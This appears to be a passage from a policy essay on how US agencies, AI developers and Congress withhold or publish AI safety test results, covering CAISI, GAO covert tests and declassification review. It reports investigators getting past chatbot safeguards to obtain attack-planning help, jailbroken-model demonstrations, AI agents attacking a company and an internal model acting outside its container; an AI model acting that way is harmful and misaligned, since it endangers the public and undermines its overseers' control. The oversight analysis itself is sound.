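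Confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both reported tests done under early access. In both cases, the testers gave their findings to the developer before the model's release and published them a few weeks after it. CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements and may have accepted stricter terms.

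The list is much weaker evidence that CAISI chose reports by their results. The 2024 reports included bad news about an American model's safeguards, and the later ones included some good news about Chinese models. V4 Pro, for instance, cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Outsiders don't know what is in the unpublished evaluations, so they can't tell whether CAISI withheld the worst results for American models, the best ones, or a fair mixture.

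### What appeared after the halt

CAISI still published some reports after the press described a halt in June 2026. On 17 July it published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated a Chinese model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute, followed six days later. It reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

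These two reports weaken the claim that security requires the government to withhold its conclusions about how well AI models can hack. CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3's ability to develop attacks four days before the developer's own deadline for releasing the model for public download. The same report gave average scores for the most capable American models. Officials have a better case for withholding conclusions about unreleased American models than about those already on sale.

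Some of the results the public most needed may still be missing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government's export controls took it offline. The article also notes that safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have told only the developers what it found. This is the uncertainty in Dye's model, and here it can benefit a developer as well as an agency.

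The British institute handled a similar gap better in 2024. Both joint reports stated that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time", so readers knew that the results existed. Because the institute withheld them for both models, readers had no reason to assume that either model had done badly.

### Models released before their safety reports

Developers have often published a safety report late, and sometimes not at all. These four cases are from 2025, before California's law required large developers to publish a report with each new model:

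| Model | Release | What the developer published later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, which browses the web and writes reports | 2 February | A system card on 25 February that rated it "medium" risk in several areas, including cybersecurity |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, as an experimental version | A short model card in mid-April, and later a fuller account of its dangerous-capability tests |
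| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card; in May, some scores for harmful answers, jailbreaks and factual errors on a web page |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | A model card on 20 August, with results from biology, chemistry and cyber tests |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model, meaning it did not surpass the most capable models. That is a reasonable ground for running fewer tests, but customers had to trust OpenAI's claim.

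A late report is less misleading than a selective one, because people can see that it is missing. Critics complained about the missing reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 within weeks of release. But they couldn't tell whether the developer had skipped the tests, disliked the results, or was slow to write them up. A report that appears six weeks late also doesn't prove that the developer ran the tests before the release.

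Disclosing that a test took place is a partial remedy for selective release, because outsiders then know what to ask for even if the results are never published. Two developers did this in 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the American and British government tests on the day of the model's release, four weeks before the governments published their findings. OpenAI's system card for o1 also disclosed that the governments had tested the model, and said that the results were "not included in this report".

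### Registering tests in advance

In a good register, the tester would record the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the danger threshold before starting. This prevents the tester from redefining the test after seeing the results. In the invented hacking test, a developer that had registered its danger threshold could not have quietly reported the 14% success rate on hard tasks instead of disclosing that the model had crossed the threshold.

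DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows why choosing the tests in advance matters. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found it closer to an American model released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 44% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, compared with 60% for Opus.

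CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and had not picked them by their results. Outsiders could verify that only if CAISI had published the list, or a cryptographic fingerprint of its test plan, before testing. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the plan, which would no longer match if anyone changed the plan later. Publishing it would not reveal any secret tasks.

A register does have drawbacks. An entry could reveal that a company is working on an unannounced model, though it could stay sealed until the model's release. A developer might also run fewer tests, since it may have to explain the result of every test it registers. To prevent this, the rules would have to require a minimum set of tests.

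Evasion is a bigger problem. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and usually the approval of an ethics committee, so many people know about it. Even so, according to Medical News Today, Kay Dickersin of Johns Hopkins University complained in 2008 that many trials were not being registered or reported, and that the average person had no idea the public register was incomplete. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon on its own computers. It could try tests privately first, then register only those it expected the model to pass.

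### Publishing the number of withheld results

It would be simpler to make each holder publish how many tests it ran and how many results it withheld. CAISI could do this almost immediately. It has already reported running more than 40 tests, so it would only have to break that number down by developer's country, type of danger and reason for withholding. If it reported withholding 30 results at developers' request and three because they were classified, the public debate would be very different than if those numbers were reversed. If a category were so small that publishing its number would reveal sensitive information, CAISI could combine it with another.

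A count is easier to manipulate than a register. A developer could divide one reassuring test into 20 parts, publish them all, withhold one alarming result, and claim to have released 95% of its findings. A count also can't detect distortion like that in the 11 antidepressant trials, whose results were public but wrongly described.

Neither remedy works unless somebody can compare the public record with what the tester did. The FDA's files made that possible for antidepressants. An auditor could check an AI developer's register against its computer logs, which record when staff ran a model and on what. If the tester is a government agency, the auditor would have to come from outside the agency and have a security clearance.

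## Whether legislators' access to secret results restrains the executive

Members of Congress could be a good check on an agency that keeps test results secret. They work outside the agency, and they don't need a security clearance to read classified material, although their staff do. They also control the agency's budget and can change the law it works under, which no private auditor can do. Someone who wants security agencies to decide alone what to keep secret can therefore argue that elected representatives would notice a bad decision.

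Whether legislators' access to secret results restrains the executive depends on what they can do after reading something alarming. A senator who can't discuss the results with anyone is in a much weaker position than a committee that can publish a report.

### What each form of access allows

The narrowest form of congressional access to secrets is a briefing for the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. The National Security Act normally requires the president to tell both intelligence committees about covert action, but in extraordinary circumstances the president may tell just these eight members.

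The full committees usually get more information. The Act requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the committees' cleared staff can spend months reading files and questioning officials.

| Form of access | Who sees the result | What a member can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing for a few leaders | As few as eight members, often without staff | Object in private |
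| Committee access | Members and cleared staff | Question officials, cut budgets and write laws |
| Report with a classified annex | The public can see the main text; Congress also sees the annex | Debate the main text openly |
| Audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The auditors, then Congress and usually the public | Get an account the agency didn't write |
| Vote to release | The public | Publish over the executive's objection, if enough colleagues agree |

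The GAO audits the executive branch for Congress. It can inspect most agencies' records and sue to get them, but it can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, lets the committee vote to publish classified information that the executive branch wants to keep secret. The committee must first notify the president, and it can publish if he doesn't object within five days. To object, he must personally write to the committee, give his reasons and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The committee can then ask the full Senate to decide. The House has a similar rule for its own intelligence committee. The Senate is not known to have ever used section 8 to publish something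 over a president's objection.

A single member can also read a secret aloud in Congress, because the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the Senate can punish a senator who does this, and agencies may share less with that senator in future.

How much legislators' access to secret AI test results restrains the executive depends largely on which agency runs the tests. The NSA's results would probably go to the intelligence committees. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it answers mainly to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee, which have less experience with secrets and can't use section 8. A White House national-security memo from June 2026 mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI,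 according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. If testing moves to the NSA, the members best informed about the results may also be the least free to discuss them.

### A senator who could not ask for advice

On 17 July 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and other officials briefed a few congressional leaders on a secret NSA programme that monitored some Americans' international communications without warrants. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Cheney by hand that day. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult his staff or counsel. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote. He put a copy of the letter in a secure room and told nobody.

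The programme continued. Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, days after *The New York Times* revealed the surveillance. Until then, the administration could say it had briefed Congress, and the public could not know that one of those briefed had objected.

Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, thought Rockefeller was making excuses. He said a senator has many ways to influence the executive branch, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." Roberts was partly right, since Rockefeller could have asked for another briefing, pressed for the whole committee to hear about the programme, or opposed its funding. But he would have found it hard to persuade colleagues to cut the budget of a programme he couldn't describe to them.

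A briefing on an AI test could leave a member just as unable to judge what he is told. Suppose the NSA tells eight leaders that a model failed all of the agency's hardest hacking tasks and is therefore safe to release. A member with a cybersecurity adviser could ask whether the testers gave the model enough attempts, or whether the tasks were badly designed. A member without an adviser would probably have to accept the NSA's conclusion. The NSA could easily reduce this problem by letting each leader bring one cleared technical adviser.

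### The committee that got its summary published

A committee with staff, time and access to files can do much more. In March 2009, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Its staff went through more than six million pages of records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages, which the committee approved in December 2012. In April 2014, the committee voted 11 to 3 to send the report's summary and findings to the executive branch for declassification.

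The executive branch returned the summary that August with about 15% of it blacked out. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, refused to publish it in that form because she thought some of the redactions hid facts that supported the findings. The CIA also wanted to remove its officers' pseudonyms, which the committee wanted to keep so that readers could see when the same officer appeared in several episodes. The CIA won much of that argument. After four more months of negotiation, the committee published the summary on 9 December with about 7% redacted.

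The published summary, about 500 pages long, concluded that the CIA's harsh techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, Congress and the public. The CIA disputed many of the findings, and Republicans on the committee complained that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. The committee also published the CIA's response and the Republicans' views, so readers could at least compare the arguments.

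The report came too late to stop the programme, which President Obama had ended in January 2009. It probably helped to prevent a repeat, since Congress passed a law in 2015 that limited interrogators to the techniques in the Army's manual. Still, the committee took almost six years to publish a summary, and an AI model would probably be out of use by the end of an inquiry that long.

The investigation also depended on who ran the committee. Republicans had won the Senate a month before the summary came out, and the new chairman, Richard Burr, soon asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full report. FOIA doesn't cover congressional records, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the full report was a congressional record even when an agency held a copy. A congressional committee can therefore keep a finding from the public more securely than most agencies can.

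### The Nunes memo

Legislators can also disclose selectively. In January 2018, Republican staff for Devin Nunes, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote a four-page memo about the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. It accused the FBI and the Justice Department of relying on a dossier of allegations about Trump without telling the court that Democrats had paid for it.

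The committee voted along party lines on 29 January to release the memo under the House's rule. At the same meeting, the majority voted against releasing a reply by the committee's Democrats. The FBI said it had grave concerns about "material omissions of fact that fundamentally impact the memo's accuracy." It could hardly list the omissions in public, because the court application was still classified. Trump approved the release anyway, and the memo came out on 2 February.

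The committee later voted unanimously to release the Democrats' reply. Trump first sent it back, citing national security, and a redacted version appeared on 24 February, after the public had heard only one side of the argument for more than three weeks. The reply pointed out that the application to the court had said the person behind the dossier's research was probably looking for information to discredit Trump's campaign.

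The memo had some basis. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general identified 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Page. He also found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigation. His report was far more useful than either memo because he could read the whole file and had less reason to pick the parts that helped one party.

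A committee could easily release AI results selectively. Members who wanted stricter rules could release the worst result from an American model, and members who opposed rules could release the best. A chamber could discourage this by requiring any committee that releases a classified result to publish the minority's response the same day and to say how many related results it had seen.

### A report the prime minister could hold back

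Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, oversees the intelligence agencies. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee must send its reports to the prime minister before publishing them. The prime minister can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work, and the committee must tell readers where it has left something out.

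Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference on 17 October 2019. Dominic Grieve, its chairman, said the agencies had already cleared it and that prime ministers normally replied within ten days. The government said it needed more time. Parliament dissolved on 6 November for an election, and Johnson approved the report for publication on 13 December, the day after he won.

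Publication then had to wait for a new committee, because the old one had ended with the old Parliament. The prime minister nominates the committee's members, and Johnson's government took until July 2020 to set it up. The government's preferred chairman, Chris Grayling, lost to Julian Lewis, a fellow Conservative with opposition support. The Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary group. The committee published the report on 21 July, nine months after sending it to Downing Street.

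The report criticised the government for not looking for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. That criticism could have been useful to voters in the December 2019 election. Nobody has proved that Johnson delayed the report for political reasons, and the law didn't require him to explain the delay.

If the president ignores the Senate committee's notice, the committee can publish after five days, whereas the British committee can't publish a report that the prime minister ignores. The American default is much better for AI results, because a model can be released within a few weeks of being tested. Britain could adopt it by letting the committee publish any passage that the prime minister hasn't objected to within, say, ten days.

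### Briefings and letters about AI in 2026

Congress has mostly used weaker tools on AI. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to an Axios report cited by Anews, a Turkish news site. The companies described their new models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the models' implications for cybersecurity. The briefings were useful because they came early, but the companies could choose what to tell the staff, who couldn't repeat the classified parts.

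Members of the committee also watched demonstrations of "jailbroken" models, altered to get around their safeguards. August Pfluger, a Republican, afterwards called what he saw "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails. He could tell the public that the models were dangerous without explaining how they had been altered. Demonstrations can mislead, though, because whoever runs one can choose the most frightening example.

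Future briefings may be harder to arrange. The president's order of 20 November requires federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work, which gives AI companies that sell to the government a reason to be cautious about briefing legislators.

Most of the other attempts were letters:

| Date | Who wrote | What they wanted | Known response |
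|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Senator Ted Budd, a Republican | Permission for CAISI to resume publishing | No public reply known; CAISI published two assessments in July |
| 3 August | Five Democratic senators | An explanation of the policy on limiting access to advanced models | No public reply known |
| 10 August | Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members | Logs and other information about security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic | Partial answers, but no logs |
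| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna | The reasons for CAISI's lack of a permanent leader and its silence on Chinese propaganda | No public reply known |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican | Details of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face | OpenAI pointed to its published report |

Senator Ted Budd's letter asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", according to his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). That wording leaves room for some secrecy. The release presents publication as a way to keep America competitive, an argument that may appeal more to the administration than one about the public's right to know.

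The five senators addressed their letter to six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, according to the U.S. Senate copy. They complained that an unpredictable "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. They gave the officials 30 days to reply and said the process ultimately needed a law. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were still asking on 6 October about industry's influence on the unreleased review framework.

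Khanna wrote as the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). By November, Congress's questions about CAISI had produced little that the public could see.

Officials can ignore letters like these with little risk. Members of the minority party usually can't issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. In 2017, the Justice Department advised that individual members, including a committee's senior minority member, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee grants it. FOIA doesn't help them much either. Agencies can't use its exemptions to withhold records from Congress, but the department applies that rule to committees and treats most individual members like any other requester.

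The minority has one stronger tool, a 1928 law that requires executive agencies to answer requests from any five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, or any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce it. Five senators on the Homeland Security Committee could use the law to request CAISI's assessments, and the executive branch would find it harder to dismiss the request as coming from individual members.

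### What the companies told Casar

Casar got further than the senators because OpenAI and Anthropic replied, but on 2 September he told both companies that their answers were "insufficient", according to the Office of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Neither company had released its logs. He said OpenAI's reply revealed significant security errors by the company and a supplier, including poor isolation of the test environment. He asked for new answers by 15 September.

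The companies had a reasonable excuse for keeping the logs from the public, since logs of AI agents breaking into a real company could show other attackers what worked. Casar might have had more success if he had asked to read them in private, perhaps with a technical expert.

He had a much better case when he asked Anthropic how often in the past year a model it was using internally had acted outside the container it was supposed to stay in, and whether the company had told any government body, the people affected or the public. He said Anthropic's response didn't address this. It's hard to see how the number alone would help an attacker, but it would help Congress judge whether the published incidents were exceptions.

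Ten representatives from both parties made a similar complaint in mid-September. They told House leaders that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

Hawley was in a stronger position than Casar because he belonged to the majority party and chaired a subcommittee. When he opened his investigation, OpenAI said it had already conducted an extensive inquiry and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access they needed to assess its models themselves. That would let the government check the company's account, but Congress would have to get the results from those agencies.

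### The GAO's tests of four chatbots

Legislators don't need the executive branch's permission to test a product that anyone can buy. GAO's *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities* (2007) describes a team of investigators, auditors and analysts, created in 2005, that covertly tests agencies' security at Congress's request. In 2026 GAO used a similar approach on AI.

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked the GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools. Investigators used survey and web-traffic data to pick four widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing with many casualties and two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. The tests took place in the spring without the developers' knowledge.

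All four chatbots applied some safeguard, such as refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques and obtained attack-planning information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable.

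The chatbots' answers contained mistakes. One suggested date didn't match any scheduled event, and other answers had inaccurate maps or missed physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The GAO changed some of its checks for safety and did not test every instruction. It assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

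The GAO published these findings on 18 November in a 61-page report, but withheld the prompts, the techniques for getting around safeguards and the detailed "recipes" for the attacks. It also didn't say which chatbot gave which answers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes the GAO's Kevin Walsh as saying the results showed that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them."

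The companies raised several fair objections. Anthropic said the tests had no comparison group, so they couldn't measure how much the chatbots added to what someone could find with an internet search. The GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the study's scope. The claim in its summary that the chatbots produced plans within hours "rather than weeks or months" is therefore too strong, because nobody knows how long the investigators would have needed on their own.

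OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. The distinction matters because, as MeriTalk (2026) reported, the investigators had assembled the final plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. The GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said ChatGPT had still provided information that someone could use in an attack.

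The GAO also acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the chatbots. If an effort like this had only a 50% chance of working on each chatbot, investigators would still succeed with all four about 6% of the time. So the tests are good evidence that a determined person could get dangerous help in spring 2026, but much weaker evidence of how often such a person would succeed.

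All four companies said they had improved their products since then. OpenAI ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. An independent repeat of the test would be more convincing.

Secrecy about the method may also have made the findings harder to check. Anthropic said it could not verify them, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reported that Anthropic's letter asked the GAO for more detail so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. The GAO had a good reason to keep the prompts from the public, but it should give each developer the prompts that worked on that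 developer's chatbot, if it hasn't already.

The GAO's tests still avoided many of the problems that had made letters and briefings ineffective. A single senator in the minority party could start one, and the GAO published its conclusions without needing another agency's approval. The main limit is that the GAO can test only the models it can access. It bought access to public chatbots, so it learned nothing about unreleased models or what CAISI and the NSA had found.

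The GAO would need to audit the agencies to count the results they withhold. It could ask CAISI how many it had withheld and why, and Congress could publish the totals. The GAO would have more trouble at the NSA, where much of the work concerns foreign intelligence.

### Bills that could require results

Congress could also pass a law requiring agencies to send it their results. Representative Jay Obernolte's bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, twice its current budget. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Obernolte thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

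More money would help CAISI test more models, but wouldn't by itself give Congress a right to see the results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come closer to doing that. As introduced, it would make developers of advanced models take part in testing by the Energy Department, which would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight based on what it learned. Congress would probably learn the general results that way, though not necessarily each model's score.

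Neither bill had become law when the House left in September for a recess that lasted through the midterm elections. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

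Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI safety and to look at requiring stricter testing. She will be able to seek subpoenas, so the administration will find her questions harder to ignore than the letters of 2026. But a president can still claim executive privilege, and a court case over a subpoena can easily last longer than an AI model stays on the market.

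A new reporting law should specify what Congress and the public receive. It could require CAISI to send the relevant committees each model's verdict, score and test conditions within 30 days, and to put the dangerous details in a classified annex. The public would receive everything except the annex.

Agencies don't always obey laws that require them to publish test results. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office must by law publish the annual reports it sends to Congress. In 2026 it ended public access to all the reports on its website, including some that had been there for years, and now only people with a Defense Department access card can read them there. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight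 concerns* (2026).

This is the mosaic argument again, and it may be stronger now that software can combine thousands of pages quickly. But foreign governments have had years to copy the old reports, so removing them protects very little. The office had also lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after a 2025 order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, so critics have some reason to suspect that the Pentagon wanted less scrutiny. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth demanding an explanation. Congressional committees could also post the reports they receive on their own websites, if those reports are unclassified.

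### State legislators

State legislators have none of these rights, although several states have passed AI safety laws and Congress has not. A federal agency can arrange a security clearance for a state official who needs one, but a legislator can't demand it. Legislators can file FOIA requests, but with the same rights as anyone else. That is why Josh Becker and his colleagues in California had to write their AI bill without reading the federal review framework.

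Legislators can give themselves access to what developers know. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised annual report on serious AI safety incidents, starting in 2027. The office doesn't have to share the confidential summaries that developers send it about the risks of using their models internally. The legislature could amend the law to let a few of its members read those summaries in private, with an expert to help them.

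## Whether independent reviewers can overturn a decision to withhold

Legislators have to think about elections, party loyalties and many other subjects. A reviewer whose job is to read withheld material could be more consistent and perhaps faster. Such reviewers already work in the US government, in the courts and, more recently, inside AI companies. Some have released information that officials wanted to keep secret, but none is known to have forced anyone to publish an AI test result.

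### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an agency or a developer withholds the 14% success rate from the invented hacking test, claiming that it would help attackers. A reviewer needs five things to overturn that decision:

- **The full text.** If she sees only the published version, she can't judge whether the missing number is dangerous.
- **Power to release it.** She must be able to order the holder to publish the number, or publish it herself.
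- **Protection from dismissal.** A holder that can sack her or cut off her access can get rid of her before she causes much trouble.
- **Technical skill.** She has to know what an attacker could do with a success rate, or have advisers who know.
- **Money from elsewhere.** If she hopes the holder will hire her again, she has a reason to let doubtful redactions pass.

A reviewer who cannot release withheld test results can still be useful if she can tell the public that a redaction is unjustified. This works only if the organization withholding them wants to avoid embarrassment.

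The table rates five kinds of reviewer that can examine what the US government withholds.

| Reviewer | Full text | Power to release | Protection from dismissal | Technical skill | Money from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency appeals panel | Yes | Yes, unless the president overrules it | No | Borrowed from the agencies | No |
| Public Interest Declassification Board | Usually | No | Weak | Limited | No |
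| Inspectors general | Yes, with exceptions | No | Weak | They can hire experts | Partly |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Yes, on counterterrorism | No | Weak | Some | Partly |
| Federal judges | If they ask for it | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |

### The appeals panel

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) can declassify a document over the objection of the agency that classified it. Its six regular members are senior officials representing the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the director of national intelligence and the president's national security adviser. The CIA also votes on cases involving its own information.

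Someone who wanted the NSA's verdict on a model would start by asking the NSA for a mandatory declassification review. She would have to describe the document well enough for staff to find it, which is hard if she doesn't know it exists. The agency normally has up to a year to answer. If it refuses, she can appeal within the agency, and if that fails, she has 60 days to appeal to the panel. The panel reads the full document, hears the agency's reasons and decides by majority vote. If it rules against the agency, the agency's head can appeal only to the president.

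Agencies lose most appeals to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), at least in part. From 1996 to the 2015 financial year, the panel reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them (about 75%), according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). It fully declassified 694, or about 29% of those it reviewed. FAS's *Instead of Ramping Up, Declassification Activity Slowed in 2011* noted that for 15 years the panel had been overturning most of the decisions it reviewed.

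This is surprising, because the members come from the same departments that classify the documents. One likely reason is that a State Department official won't get the blame if an old Pentagon memo causes trouble, and has no reason to hide something that embarrasses the Pentagon. So a reviewer can work in government and still be useful, as long as she isn't from the office that made the decision.

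The 75% covers only refusals that requesters chose to appeal, so agencies may be wrong about a much smaller share of their secrets. Suppose an agency has 10,000 classified documents and 1,000 of them contain something it should release. If requesters are good at picking cases, they might appeal 100 refusals and win 75, although the agency was wrong about only 10% of its documents. Many of the documents are also old, so a decision that was right when an official made it may be wrong by the time the panel votes.

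The panel would be much less useful for AI results. An appeal can take years, which is too long for a verdict on a new model. The panel also handles only classified information, so it couldn't release an unclassified CAISI assessment that officials had decided not to publish. And a ruling on one document doesn't stop an agency from classifying the next one in the same way. Unredacted complained that the panel's good example had not had "an appreciable impact" on some agencies.

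People who already have the result have a better route. Under President Obama's 2009 order, anyone authorised to hold classified information can challenge its classification, and can take the challenge to the appeals panel if the agency rejects it. The order forbids retaliation. A CAISI scientist with a security clearance could argue that a verdict should be public without having to guess what to ask for, but couldn't discuss it publicly in the meantime.

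### Boards and inspectors who can only recommend

The Public Interest Declassification Board can't release anything itself, but a congressional committee can ask it to review an agency's refusal to declassify particular records. The board then sends its recommendation to the president. The president appoints five of its nine members, and congressional leaders appoint the other four. If the board recommended publishing the conclusion of a model's tests, the president would have to reject the advice of people who had read the evidence in order to withhold it.

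Inspectors general have more investigators and better access. The Commerce Department's inspector general, for example, could examine whether security or a wish to protect somebody led officials to stop CAISI from publishing. If inspectors general find a very serious problem, they can report it to the head of the agency, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general can't declassify what they find. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing some inquiries on national security grounds, but has to tell Congress.

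Inspectors general have weak protection from dismissal. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing one. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's, without giving notice. In September, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again.

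The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had a similar problem. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007 to check whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Its five seats have fixed terms, no more than three members may belong to one party, and the board can read classified records. In January 2025 the White House removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican and no quorum. Two of the Democrats sued and won in May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold in July, so the board still couldn't vote on a new report.

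Even a full board would have had little to do with most AI tests, because its job is to review counterterrorism programmes. Its experience is more useful as a warning to anyone designing a new reviewer that fixed terms and seats for both parties offer little protection if the president can remove members anyway.

### What a judge can do

Federal judges have the best protection of any reviewer because they hold office for life. In a FOIA lawsuit, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies, usually with an index of the withheld records and an official's sworn declaration about the harm that disclosure would cause. The judge can also read the records in private. If no exemption applies, the judge can order the agency to release them.

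In 1973, the Supreme Court held that judges could not question an official's claim that a record was classified. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, to let them. But judges still give officials' declarations a lot of weight. They normally accept a claim of harm if it is logical or plausible, even if they might not have reached the same conclusion. A judge will be reluctant to overrule the NSA on what would help a hacker, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in the MKULTRA case.

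Judge Christopher Cooper's ruling of 2 September 2025 gives a good idea of how far this deference goes. A privacy group had sued for records about intelligence agencies' purchases of Americans' personal data. The Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* summarises the result:

| Withheld material | The agency's explanation | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
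| Parts of a letter from two senators about a CIA programme | The passages quote and summarise classified information | Keep secret |
| Parts of meeting minutes and an email from a defence intelligence agency | They would reveal sources and how analysts use commercial data | Keep secret |
| Two paragraphs and an 11-page email chain | They concern "intelligence sources and methods" | Not enough to justify classified status |

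The explanation for the last group was "little more than boilerplate language", and Cooper wrote that "deference is not equivalent to acquiescence." He also rejected the agency's claim that some of the pages were protected as internal deliberation, because the agency had mostly restated the legal test. But he didn't order the agency to release the pages. He accepted that the lawyers' advice on three of them could stay secret, and asked for a better explanation of some of the others.

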